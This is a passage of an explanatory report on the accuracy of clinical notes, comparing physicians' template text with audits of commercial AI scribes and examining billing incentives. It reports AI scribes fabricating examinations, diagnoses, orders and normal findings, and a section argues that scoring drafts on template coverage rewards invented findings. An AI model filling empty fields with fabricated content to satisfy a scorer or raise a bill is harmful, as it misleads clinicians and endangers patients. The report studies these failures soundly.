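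The median length of the 2.7 million Oregon notes rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Over the same period, the median share of text identical to the author's previous note on the same patient rose from 48% to 59%. Notes with more template text tended to be longer, though the study could not show that templates caused the growth. However, Rule and colleagues cite a multicentre project in which a standardised template and some training led residents to write shorter and better notes.

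The largest count of duplicate text covers 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Steinkamp and colleagues treated text as duplicate if it was part of a ten-word sequence that had already appeared in the patient's record. By that measure, 50.1% of all text was duplicate, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may be because the collection starts in 2015, so the earliest notes had little earlier text to match.

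None of these studies checked whether the text was true. Copied text, such as an allergy, can be correct, and clinicians can invent examination findings when they type a new note, so measuring unfounded entries requires someone to observe or record the visit.

### What doctors documented and what they did

For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had trained observers follow emergency medicine residents in two teaching hospitals. The researchers told the residents it was a time-and-motion study and revealed its real purpose only afterwards, so that the residents would not document more carefully than usual. Three of the 12 residents then withdrew, leaving nine residents and 180 encounters.

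The observers audio-recorded each encounter and marked every examination manoeuvre on a checklist. Researchers then counted how many of the body systems in the final note matched what had happened. For the physical examination, they included only entries that an observer could verify. They included "lungs clear to auscultation" but not "respirations unlabored", because an observer can see a doctor use a stethoscope. If a symptom could belong to more than one system, they chose the interpretation that favoured the doctor.

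Even so, the recordings confirmed only 755 of the 1,961 systems documented in the review of systems (38.5%). The median note listed 14 systems, while the median conversation covered five. Observers confirmed 760 of 1,429 systems in the physical examination (53.2%), leaving about 3.7 per note unconfirmed.

The stock sentence saying that all other systems were negative appeared in 97 of 177 notes and accounts for much of the gap in the review of systems. When the researchers excluded it, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%, so nearly half of the systems that doctors had documented individually still lacked confirmation.

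The unconfirmed examinations followed a pattern. The table shows how many of the documented examinations of each region lacked confirmation.

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen or genitourinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

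Doctors usually examined the part of the body the patient came in about. Most unsupported entries concerned other parts, which doctors had less clinical reason to examine but which a whole-body template still had headings for. US billing rules at the time also rewarded longer examinations. Pressure to complete the note would explain this pattern, but Berdahl and colleagues could not test that explanation because they did not track which text came from templates.

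Human scribes helped with about half of the notes, all of them at one hospital. With a scribe, 53.6% of the physical examination was confirmed, compared with 52.8% without one. The study was too small to rule out a difference, but notes written with a scribe were not obviously more accurate.

Some of the unconfirmed entries may have had a basis. An observer could have missed a brief manoeuvre or a return to the bedside, and a resident may have taken an answer from a nurse's note. The supervising doctor, who also signed the final note, may have examined the patient separately. All nine residents came from one training programme, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

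Two studies at the VA also found unsupported entries. In *How accurate is the medical record?* (2020), Saul Weiner, Wang and colleagues sent actors with hidden recorders to see 36 physicians, who believed they were treating real patients. The 105 notes contained 181 findings that had not occurred during the visits, about 1.7 per note, and left out 455 that should have been recorded.

*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared notes with transcripts of 49 visits by real patients. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the reviewers could not verify in the transcript. The team thinks templates probably contributed, because the VA's system can insert generic examination findings. The reviewers looked for information that they expected a transcript to contain, but they could still have counted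 a real examination as unverifiable if the doctor did it in silence.

These numbers are not directly comparable with an AI scribe's error rate. Asgari and colleagues' 0.4 hallucinated sentences per note, for example, came from mock consultations that doctors checked sentence by sentence, while Berdahl and colleagues counted body systems in real emergency visits. A fair comparison has to judge physicians' and AI scribes' notes on the same visits by the same standard. Palm and colleagues came closer, but their physicians wrote from recordings for a study. The emergency residents' results suggest that ordinary notes, written on a shift with a template at hand, could contain more unfounded entries than those physicians' notes did.

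### What an AI scribe does with an empty heading

A language model can produce the same normal examination text that a template button inserts if its prompt or the notes it was trained on lead it to fill every section. Chen and Hirschberg (2024) tested this in *Exploring Robustness in Doctor-Patient Conversation Summarization* with conversations that usually lacked material for some of the SOAP headings.

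Researchers tested LED, a language model that another team had fine-tuned on ACI-Bench, a public collection whose notes contain all the SOAP sections. They gave it short dialogues from another public collection, MTS-Dialog, in which each reference note covers a single topic. LED wrote notes much longer than the references and added irrelevant or unfaithful content, apparently imitating its training notes. The problem was worst in the Objective section, because a short conversation about family history or a flu shot contains nothing to report there.

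Chen and Hirschberg also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their prompt prohibited information that the conversation did not explicitly mention and told the models to skip a section, or write "N/A", if they had nothing for it. Both models invented far less than LED. In the paper's example, though, both added unsupported content under Assessment and Plan, and across the whole test this section had the most invented medical terms for its length. The researchers attribute this to the models' tendency to offer their own suggestions. The instruction therefore helped, but it did not reliably stop the models from filling sections that should have been left empty.

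Their measure was crude. A program counted the medical terms in a note that did not appear in the dialogue, then divided the count by the note's length. It would treat "influenza" as invented if the patient had said "flu". It could also miss an invented normal finding that used words from the conversation, such as "no chest pain" after a patient mentioned a relative's chest pain. The models are also several generations old, so their rates are a poor guide to current products. However, commercial scribes tested in 2026 still documented physical examinations for telephone consultations.

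Removing the headings would cause a different problem, because models omit more findings without them. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised ACI-Bench conversations without headings, they left out much of the objective information, and word overlap with the Objective sections of the reference notes was only about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt asked for SOAP sections, the overlap rose to 0.42 for GPT-3.5 and 0.45 for GPT-4. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the headings, but they must decide what should appear under a heading when there are no findings.

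In the cough visit, where nobody examined the woman's heart, a scribe could handle that heading in three ways.

| Design | Text under "Heart" | What a later reader would conclude | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it blank | None | The note has no heart finding | The doctor may have listened without saying so, or the software may have missed it |
| Mark the gap | "Not discussed" | The recording contained nothing about the heart | Extra text in the note |
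| Fill with a normal finding | "Heart sounds normal" | Someone listened and heard nothing abnormal | The entry is a fabrication |

The normal finding saves time if the doctor examined the heart without saying anything, because the draft already contains the right words. But the software cannot distinguish that visit from one in which nobody listened to the heart. If the clinician overlooks a blank, the signed note has an omission, whereas an overlooked false normal leaves a fabrication that looks exactly like a real finding.

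Marking the gap gives the clinician the most useful prompt. "Not examined" would be wrong if the clinician examined the patient without describing it aloud, and "N/A" could mean that the item was irrelevant, unavailable or never raised. "Not mentioned in the recording" is better because the software can check whether it is true. But too many such lines would make the note hard to read, and a full review of systems for the cough visit would contain 12 of them.

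A sensible compromise is to mark gaps only where the missing answer matters, as with drug allergies, and to leave out other empty headings. The clinician can then replace each marker before signing. Asgari and colleagues' revised prompt allowed something similar, but their experiment could not isolate its effect.

Scoring drafts on template coverage encourages AI scribes to invent normal findings for fields the visit didn't cover. A scribe could write "not discussed" instead, but the scorer may or may not count that as filling the field. A developer who wants scribes to report gaps has to stop deducting points for leaving those fields blank.

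### When another AI model reads the note

Copied text spreads errors because later authors reuse it. AI summaries may spread errors the same way, since hospitals increasingly use language models to read records as well as write them. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this on records from 300 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a research database that predates AI-written notes. They changed the records in controlled ways, then asked language models to write the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

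In one experiment, an AI model summarised the notes so far, and the researchers inserted its summaries into the record. For comparison, they inserted copied human text or generic boilerplate of the same length in the same places. The inserted text made up 5% to 50% of the final record.

Inserting copied text or boilerplate into the record had little effect on the discharge summaries that models wrote from it, but inserting AI summaries made the discharge summaries worse. When inserted text filled half the record, an LLM judge rated their accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied text. When it filled a quarter, the discharge summaries from all seven models overlapped less with the clinician's version with AI summaries than with copied text.

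The harm came from what the AI summaries contained, not from their wording. When the researchers had the model rephrase the copied human notes while keeping their content, the new versions did about as well as the originals. The harm was modest, about half the size of the difference between two attempts by the same model at the same summary.

The discharge summaries also became longer and included more claims that were not in the clinician's version. Liu and colleagues scored these claims as unsupported, but some may have been true details that the clinician chose to leave out. The share of claims that contradicted the clinician's version barely changed. The decline may therefore have come more from padding than from false statements, although the lower accuracy ratings suggest that padding was not the only problem.

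The other experiment concerned diagnostic overcall, in which a note lists a possible diagnosis that the record does not support. For example, a patient's repeated questions might be the only reason a clinician writes that a cancer is unlikely to have returned. An AI model could misread this as a sign that the clinician is actively considering a recurrence.

To imitate such errors, the researchers had a model rephrase a passage from each record and then add a diagnosis, worded as a possibility, that seemed absent from the chart. They compared discharge summaries written from records with and without the addition. The main reader model repeated 24.6% of added diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do, a difference that could be due to chance. Across five other reader models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%, and the two that summarized the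 original records most accurately repeated the most added diagnoses.

The readers almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and rarely stated it as confirmed. Overall quality scores did not change consistently, because one extra diagnosis has little effect on the score for a whole summary. A hospital that monitored only those scores would probably miss the problem.

Gurgenci, the clinician on the team, reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be genuine overcalls. Most of the others were reasonable given the rest of the record, so the 24.6% does not mean that the model repeated a quarter of genuine overcalls. The search for absent diagnoses relied on official code titles and a list of synonyms, so it could also miss a condition that the chart described in other words.

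Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls reached the discharge summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The team had deliberately chosen equal numbers of repeated and unrepeated diagnoses for review, so this proportion does not estimate the usual rate. The additions were also somewhat artificial, since about 95% used the official code title word for word, which clinicians seldom do. Longer additions seemed to spread more often than short ones.

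The reader models had instructions to write only from the notes and to preserve any uncertainty in them. For the most part, a model that repeated an overcall was following those instructions. The diagnosis was unfounded when it entered the record, but the next writer could cite a note that mentioned it. Checking the discharge summary against the record would therefore miss the error, and finding it would require checking the evidence behind the original note.

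## What audits of deployed AI scribes have found

Several teams have compared the notes that commercial AI scribes produce with the consultations they document. These audits can show how often unfounded entries occur, but not whether pressure to make notes complete caused them. Most used simulated visits. Testing several products on the same visit requires a recording to replay, and recording actors raises fewer privacy problems than recording patients.

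### Counting errors in 565 notes

Fox and colleagues at Composo, an evaluation company, published the most detailed audit in August 2026. They put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C and decline to identify. Of the consultations, 57 came from PriMock57, a set of mock British primary care visits, and 45 from ACI-Bench. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A wrote two notes per visit, using two templates, and the others wrote one, for a total of 565 notes.

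Language models did the counting:

1. Claude Opus 5 checked every note against its transcript twelve times. In eleven of these passes it looked for one particular kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. The passes produced 13,678 suspected errors.
2. The same model dropped the ones it rated unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, a model from a different developer, each reviewed every remaining item, with instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to. A third model settled disagreements. Only 618 findings survived.

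Two passes could flag the same mistake, so the 618 findings include duplicates. Grouping them leaves about 265 distinct errors by one method and between 352 and 529 by another. Counting notes avoids this problem, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one surviving finding. The planted details did not inflate this figure, since 18.3% of notes from the visits that contained them had a finding, compared with 43.4% in PriMock57.

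None of the products had a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex. Leaving out invented names and sexes lowers the share of notes with a finding to 27.3%, and leaving out invented dates as well lowers it to 24.8%. The lower figure better represents a scribe connected to a clinic's records, though it assumes that a record would have prevented all of these errors and caused no new ones.

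Two clinicians checked small samples of the models' work. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The samples also included, unmarked, 13 suspected errors that the models had rated important but rejected. The clinicians judged all 13 to be real, so the models may have been too strict. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree with any suspected error they were shown.

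The five largest groups of findings cover 343 of the 618.

| Type of error | Findings | Distinct errors (approximate) | Consultations | Products | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines wrong or missing | 111 | 47 | 33 | A, B, C | A paracetamol dose of up to two tablets became one |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A, B, C | An inaudible name became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
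| Working diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | 22 | A | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice |
| Relative time turned into a calendar date | 44 | 20 | 17 | B, C | "Yesterday" became a specific date |
| Examination written into a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 | B, C | The patient's account of a rash became an examination finding |

The first group contains both omissions and unfounded entries. One note recorded ibuprofen as nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, and another recorded the skin moisturiser Cetraben as cetirizine, an antihistamine. The names in each pair sound alike, so speech recognition is a more likely cause than pressure to fill in the note.

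The invented examinations bear more directly on completeness. A telephone consultation leaves little to put under the examination heading, and Scribes B and C filled it with what the patient had told the doctor. Ten consultations are a small sample, and the team could not calculate a rate because it did not know how many of the other consultations were remote. Some smaller groups of findings look similar, however. Twenty findings concern advice that the clinician did not give or denials of symptoms that nobody had asked about. Another 13 concern vital signs that nobody measured during the visit or that the scribe garbled. One note recorded a patient's home temperature reading as an observed 13.7°C.

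Findings appeared in 21.3% of Scribe A's notes, 40.4% of B's and 42.3% of C's, but Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products. Scribe A received written transcripts while B and C received replayed audio, so only B and C could make speech-recognition errors. Scribe A also contributed twice as many notes. The order also depends on how findings are counted. B and C swap places under a more lenient review, and leaving out invented identities and dates changes which product looks worst.

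### How the reviewer's instruction changes the count

To measure how much the reviewing standard mattered, the team had Claude Opus 5 re-review the 1,295 suspected errors in 115 of the notes, using the same evidence and settings but a new instruction. The original instruction told it to reject a suspected error whenever it could defend doing so, and to reject when in doubt. The new one told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

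| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tie-breaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

A vendor could truthfully report that either 28% or 97% of these notes contain an error. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude. Adding a second model and a tie-breaker to Claude made almost no difference.

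The lenient review upheld all 134 findings that the strict panel had upheld in this sample, plus others that the panel had rejected. Many of these additional findings concern minor problems with how the notes were organized. For example, the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the strict panel upheld 4.3%. Some of the additional findings may be serious, though, because the strict panel had also rejected the 13 important errors that the clinicians considered genuine.

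A hospital therefore cannot compare one vendor's 5% with another's 20% if different reviewers applied different standards to different visits. Composo has a commercial interest in buyers asking about evaluation methods, but it has released its prompts and its models' verdicts, so anyone who finds its standard too strict or too lenient can rerun the audit with a different one.

### Ontario's test before buying

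The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, tested AI scribes before approving 20 vendors. Vendors first declared that their products met a list of requirements, including the ability to generate comprehensive notes. Each vendor then received the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes.

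All 20 approved products made errors. Nine fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Evaluators also saw a note that recorded "no masses found," a stock template phrase for a normal finding, although nobody had discussed masses during the visit. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

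These figures count products rather than notes, which makes fabrication look more common. If every product had about a 26% chance of fabricating something in any given note, and the evaluators caught every case, nine products in 20 would be expected to do so at least once in two attempts. Two recordings are also too few to show whether a product with no detected fabrications rarely fabricates or avoided it by chance.

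The vendors generated the notes offline and only had to sign a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that a vendor could have processed each recording several times. If any vendor did so and submitted its best attempt, the results overstate how well its product performs.

Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points available, while a business presence in Ontario counted for 159. The overall pass mark was 371 and there was no minimum score for accuracy, so a product that scored zero for accuracy could still pass. The average approved vendor scored 405 points, 12 of them for accuracy, and would have passed without those 12. This scoring gives vendors little reason to spend money on removing fabricated content. Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to increase the weight on accuracy, security and bias, arguing that its mandatory and scored criteria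 together already gave these enough weight, but it agreed to set minimum scores in future.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors occurred while officials were reviewing the products, "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026) reports that he also said doctors make the final decisions about prescriptions and similar matters. Crawford is right that the auditor did not examine notes from real appointments. But the figures describe the products that the province went on to approve, and there is no obvious reason to expect a product that invents a referral from a clean test recording to stop doing so in a clinic.

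### Errors in real visits

Taylor and colleagues provide the best figures from actual appointments. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. The physicians assessed 356 of these themselves, usually on the day of the visit.

Of the 356 notes in the survey, 64 (18%) had reported omissions and 41 (11.5%) had reported hallucinations. In addition, 33 notes (9.3%) had "accidental inclusions", the survey's term for material from the visit that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. One note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Most of these errors would count as distortions. About two-thirds of the notes (242) had no reported problem.

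The physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 to 5. Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained an error rated 4 or 5. One included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

These physicians knew what they had examined without saying so aloud, which an auditor with a transcript would not, but they relied on memory for everything else. They were volunteers who had chosen to adopt the technology early, and most assessed fewer than the 20 notes requested. They may have skipped busy days or been more forgiving than other doctors would be. The notes are from 2024, so the percentages do not describe current products.

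*Ambient AI in primary care* reports a survey of British family doctors. Of the 141 respondents who used a scribe in August 2025, 32% said that errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported frequent errors with significant or critical implications. Even so, 55% rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones. These are percentages of doctors, so they don't show how many notes contained errors.

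Patients have found errors too. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 volunteered accounts. In several accounts, the patient noticed an error that the health professional had missed. One of these patients, also a health professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had to ask for a correction.

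*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further cases. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage, but the scribe dropped "null" and the patient was told they had the condition. Another scribe recorded a different drug with a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had advised the patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The first two errors are distortions and the third is a fabrication. A fourth scribe left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

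Forty-four volunteered accounts cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because people with complaints are more likely to write in. Many patients would also have no reason to connect an error with a scribe. Of the 2,795 poll respondents who had an appointment in the previous year, nearly 90% were unaware of a scribe, either because none was present or because nobody had told them. The accounts are still useful because they concern text that reached patients, whereas most audits examine only drafts.

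### Comparison with human note-takers

One patient told Healthwatch England that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. The watchdog considers it unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes. Answering this requires error rates for both, but the audit by Fox and colleagues had no human notes for comparison.

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration made such a comparison in a study published in April 2026 in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They recorded five simulated primary care visits. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from each recording, and six raters scored the notes on a modified PDQI-9 without knowing who wrote them. The modified version covers ten qualities, including freedom from hallucination and bias, and has a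 maximum score of 50.

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that human notes scored higher than AI notes for all five visits. They also scored higher on all ten qualities, according to the trade journal Federal Practitioner. For a visit about acute low back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 points and the AI notes 20.3. The gaps widened when there was background noise or the speakers wore masks, which suggests that the AI scribes' difficulty was partly in recognizing speech.

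In Reddy's study, the AI notes fared worst on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. In contrast, AI notes scored higher than human ones on thoroughness in the two smaller comparisons by Palm and Memon. The recordings may explain part of the difference, since two of the five visits included accented speech, one had noise and one had masks. The mix of products may explain more, because Palm tested only Suki's scribe, while Reddy's average covers 11 products, some of which may have been poor. Contracts with the vendors prevented Reddy's team from reporting results for individual products.

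In Reddy's study, the human notes may also have been better than usual because the clinicians were writing for research and had no patients waiting. The raters scored the notes without counting errors, so their preference for the human notes doesn't show how many unfounded entries either group wrote.

Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow who led an earlier study of five scribes, pointed out to Federal Practitioner that the comparison used unedited AI drafts, which a clinician would normally correct before adding them to the chart. Even less is known about the health outcomes of patients whose clinicians use scribes. In their editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) call the safety of scribes an urgent unanswered question and ask for data on outcomes with scribes and with other kinds of note-taking.

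### Whether omissions or fabrications dominate

Most audits that sort errors by type find far more omissions than fabrications. In the test by Biro and colleagues, 31 of 44 drafts contained an error, and omissions were the most common kind for both products. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) rated the notes of six products used in Canada good to excellent but repeatedly found omissions (*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*).

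In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played eight simulated British consultations to seven products and compared the notes with transcripts. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, factual inaccuracies 8.3% and hallucinations 7.8%. The hallucinations included a non-smoker recorded as a pipe smoker. Four of the seven products also added a diagnosis that the clinician had not proposed, usually an enlarged prostate in a visit about prostate symptoms.

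Fox and colleagues are the exception. By their count, only 23.1% of findings were omissions, while 29.3% were additions and 33.5% were wrong statements.

| Study | Who counted | What they counted | Unit | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Language models; clinicians checked samples | Errors that survived attempts to reject them | Note (565) | 31.3% had at least one |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Medical professionals assessing bids | Fabrications, wrong drugs, missing details | Product (20, with two notes each) | 9 fabricated, 12 had a wrong drug, 17 missed details |
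| Taylor and colleagues | The physicians who saw the patients | Omissions, hallucinations, accidental inclusions, bias | Note (356) | Omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5% |
| Biro and colleagues | Residents who had read the scripts aloud | Errors in four classes | Error (127, in 44 notes) | 69% were omissions |
| Draper and colleagues | Researchers with transcripts; doctors rated severity | Omissions, inaccuracies, hallucinations | Error | 83.8% were omissions |
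| Reddy and colleagues | Raters who did not know the author | Ten qualities of a note | Score out of 50 | Human notes scored higher in all five visits |
| Healthwatch England | Patients | Errors they happened to notice | Volunteered account (44) | No rate |

The audits disagree partly because some count errors and others count notes. A note that leaves out six facts adds six to a count of errors but only one to a count of notes. Omissions outnumber hallucinations by more than ten to one in Draper's count of errors but by only about three to two in Taylor's count of notes. When Fox and colleagues counted notes, they found omissions in 15.4%, close to Taylor's 18%, although the two methods differ so much that the match could be a coincidence.

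The reviewing standard also affects how many errors of each kind an audit reports. Fox's models upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can settle most suspected fabrications by searching the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note, and these models had instructions to reject anything arguable. They also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which accounted for ten of 40 rejections the team examined. If the models had upheld omissions at the same rate as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class.

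Reviewers without such an instruction set their own threshold for what counts as an omission. Physicians in Taylor's survey judged whether the draft left out something they would have included, so a physician who likes long notes would report more omissions than one who likes short ones.

Audits that define fabrication narrowly can undercount it. Draper's definition covers "no chest pain" when nobody discussed chest pain, but the narrower definitions that Taylor and Biro used can miss it. Pressure for completeness would be most likely to produce this kind of fabrication, so the two audits could miss many of the fabrications it causes.

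The gap in frequency between hallucinations and omissions is smaller among serious errors. Doctors rated 18.8% of the hallucinations in Draper's study as very relevant to the patient's care or potentially fatal, compared with 5.3% of the omissions. Omissions were so much more common that they still made up 60% of the errors at that level. In Taylor's study, nine notes had a hallucination rated 4 or 5 for severity, and seven had an omission rated that high. Asgari and colleagues similarly found that hallucinations were rarer than omissions but more often serious.

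Omissions are therefore the more common error, though probably by a smaller margin than in the largest reported figures, and it is uncertain which kind does more harm. Unfounded entries can also be distortions, such as the wrong drugs recorded in Ontario. Distortions often outnumber fabrications and can be just as dangerous.

### Whether products that omit less invent more

If pressure for completeness causes fabrication, products with fewer omissions might be expected to have more unfounded entries. Two audits found slight signs of this. Biro's product A made more omissions than product B but only about half as many additions and wrong statements. Among the group of products in Fox's audit, only Scribe A dropped working diagnoses, and only B and C invented examinations.

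Neither pattern is strong evidence. Biro's is based on only two products and 20 unfounded entries, and Fox's could reflect the difference between reading a transcript and listening to audio. Scribe A's templates might also lack a place for the diagnosis.

Other results, however, suggest that omission and fabrication can occur together. In Ontario, 17 of the 20 products missed details and nine fabricated content, so at least six did both. The AI notes in Reddy's study scored lower than human notes on thoroughness and also on freedom from hallucination and bias. A product with poor speech recognition or a weak language model could easily omit real facts and invent false ones in the same note.

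Draper and colleagues examined note length, a rough proxy for completeness. Each product tended to write notes of about the same length, even though one consultation lasted around five minutes and another around 11. A product that aims for a fixed length might pad the note for a short visit and omit details from the note for a long one, but the researchers found no significant relationship between length and the number of errors (a rank correlation of 0.12, where 0 means no relationship). That test combined all types of error, so if longer notes contained fewer omissions but more fabrications, the two effects could cancel out.

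## Coding yield and the rise in billed intensity

Coding yield is the billing value of the codes that a note can justify. Adding the right entry raises the yield, even if nothing in the consultation supports that entry. US bills have been moving towards higher-paying codes for more than a decade, and several studies have examined whether AI scribes are speeding this up. Fabrication is one of at least four possible reasons for a higher bill.

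### Which entries raise the level of a visit

Before 2021, documenting many normal findings could raise the fee for an office visit, because the billing level depended partly on how many items of history and examination the note listed. This count stopped affecting the level of most other visits in 2023. CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2026) covers the 2023 changes, which also merged the codes for hospital inpatient and observation visits.

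Clinicians now choose the billing level of most visits by time or by the difficulty of the medical decisions. A visit qualifies for a level by difficulty if at least two of three factors meet that level: the patient's problems, the information to weigh and the risk of the treatment. The table gives Medicare's 2026 fees for established patients seen in a doctor's office, from a list published by the American Urological Association (AUA).

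| Level (code) | Medical decisions | Time | Relative value units | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (99212) | Straightforward | 10–19 minutes | 1.78 | $59.45 |
| 3 (99213) | Low difficulty | 20–29 minutes | 2.85 | $95.19 |
| 4 (99214) | Moderate difficulty | 30–39 minutes | 4.06 | $135.61 |
| 5 (99215) | High difficulty | 40–54 minutes | 5.76 | $192.39 |

Relative value units (RVUs) measure the resources a service uses. CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) explains that each service has units for the clinician's work, practice expenses and malpractice costs. Medicare multiplies the total by a conversion factor, about $33.40 in 2026 for most doctors, and adjusts for local costs.

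The invented cough visit is a level 4. The woman's treatment for a chronic illness, high blood pressure, is causing a side effect, which makes the problem moderate. Changing a prescription drug makes the risk moderate too. If a hurried doctor types only "Cough for ten days, chest clear, return in four weeks if no better," the note describes a minor illness and no treatment. It therefore supports level 3, and the doctor is paid $40.42 less for the same work.

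Other additions to the short note would have different effects.

| Entry added to the short note | Did it happen? | Level the note then supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Heart sounds normal", "no chest pain" and ten more normal findings | No | 3 |
| "Chest X-ray ordered" | No, the plan was conditional | 3 |
| "Cough probably from lisinopril; change to losartan" | Yes | 4 |
| "High blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, both stable; continue current medicines" | No | 4 |
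| "Total time today: 42 minutes" | No, the visit took six | 5 |

The normal findings add nothing to the fee, and a single test is too little information to change the visit level. The invented diabetes raises the level because two stable chronic illnesses count as a moderate problem and managing their drugs counts as a moderate risk. If the note already recorded the switch to losartan, the invented diabetes would not change the visit fee, but it could still raise the risk score used to set a private Medicare plan's payments.

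Pressure to fill a template and pressure to raise a bill encourage different unfounded entries. Invented normal findings help fill a template but no longer raise the fee for an office visit. Extra diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and minutes can raise it, and AI scribes have produced some of these too, such as the added diagnoses in the test by Draper and colleagues and the invented orders for blood tests in Ontario.

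A note can meet the requirements for a billing level without justifying the bill. CMS treats medical necessity as the main criterion for payment, in addition to the requirements of each code. A doctor who sees a patient for a cold should therefore not review two stable illnesses that needed no attention in order to bill level 4.

When clinicians bill a visit by time, the total includes the minutes they spend reading the record and writing the note on the day of the visit. A scribe that saves documentation time should therefore slightly lower the level of visits honestly billed this way. A rise in that level would need some other explanation.

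### What vendors say about coding gains

Vendors first sold scribes mainly as a way to save doctors time, but *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) describes a shift towards selling them as a source of revenue. When Ambience Healthcare announced new funding in July 2025, it called its product the leading ambient AI system for "documentation, coding, and clinical documentation integrity" and said that it "drives revenue-cycle performance".

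Abridge, another vendor, reported an 11% rise in work RVUs at Riverside Health in Virginia, along with 14% more documented diagnoses of the kind that affect risk scores. Ambience says its product brings in an extra $13,000 per clinician a year. In a case study of Suki's scribe, cited in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), one health system billed 7% more level 4 visits and 5% more level 5 visits for established patients, worth $1,004 per provider a month.

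These figures come from customers that vendors chose to write about. Without a comparison group, a before-and-after figure also includes changes that would have happened anyway. The figures still show that vendors compete on coding yield, but not that any vendor trains its model on billing value. Competition on coding yield is part of the first premise in the argument that completeness pressure causes fabrication. Jhaveri and colleagues raised the idea of training on billing value but did not test it.

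*An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, a thematic analysis of clinicians' comments, found that several doubted that AI scribes let them see more patients. Many instead valued the scribes for complete documentation, help with coding and the wording that insurers require.

AI scribes cost $300 to $500 a month per user, according to Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, in NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*. A hospital that pays $3,600 to $6,000 a year per clinician has to recover the money through more visits, higher codes or savings elsewhere.

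### The UCSF comparison

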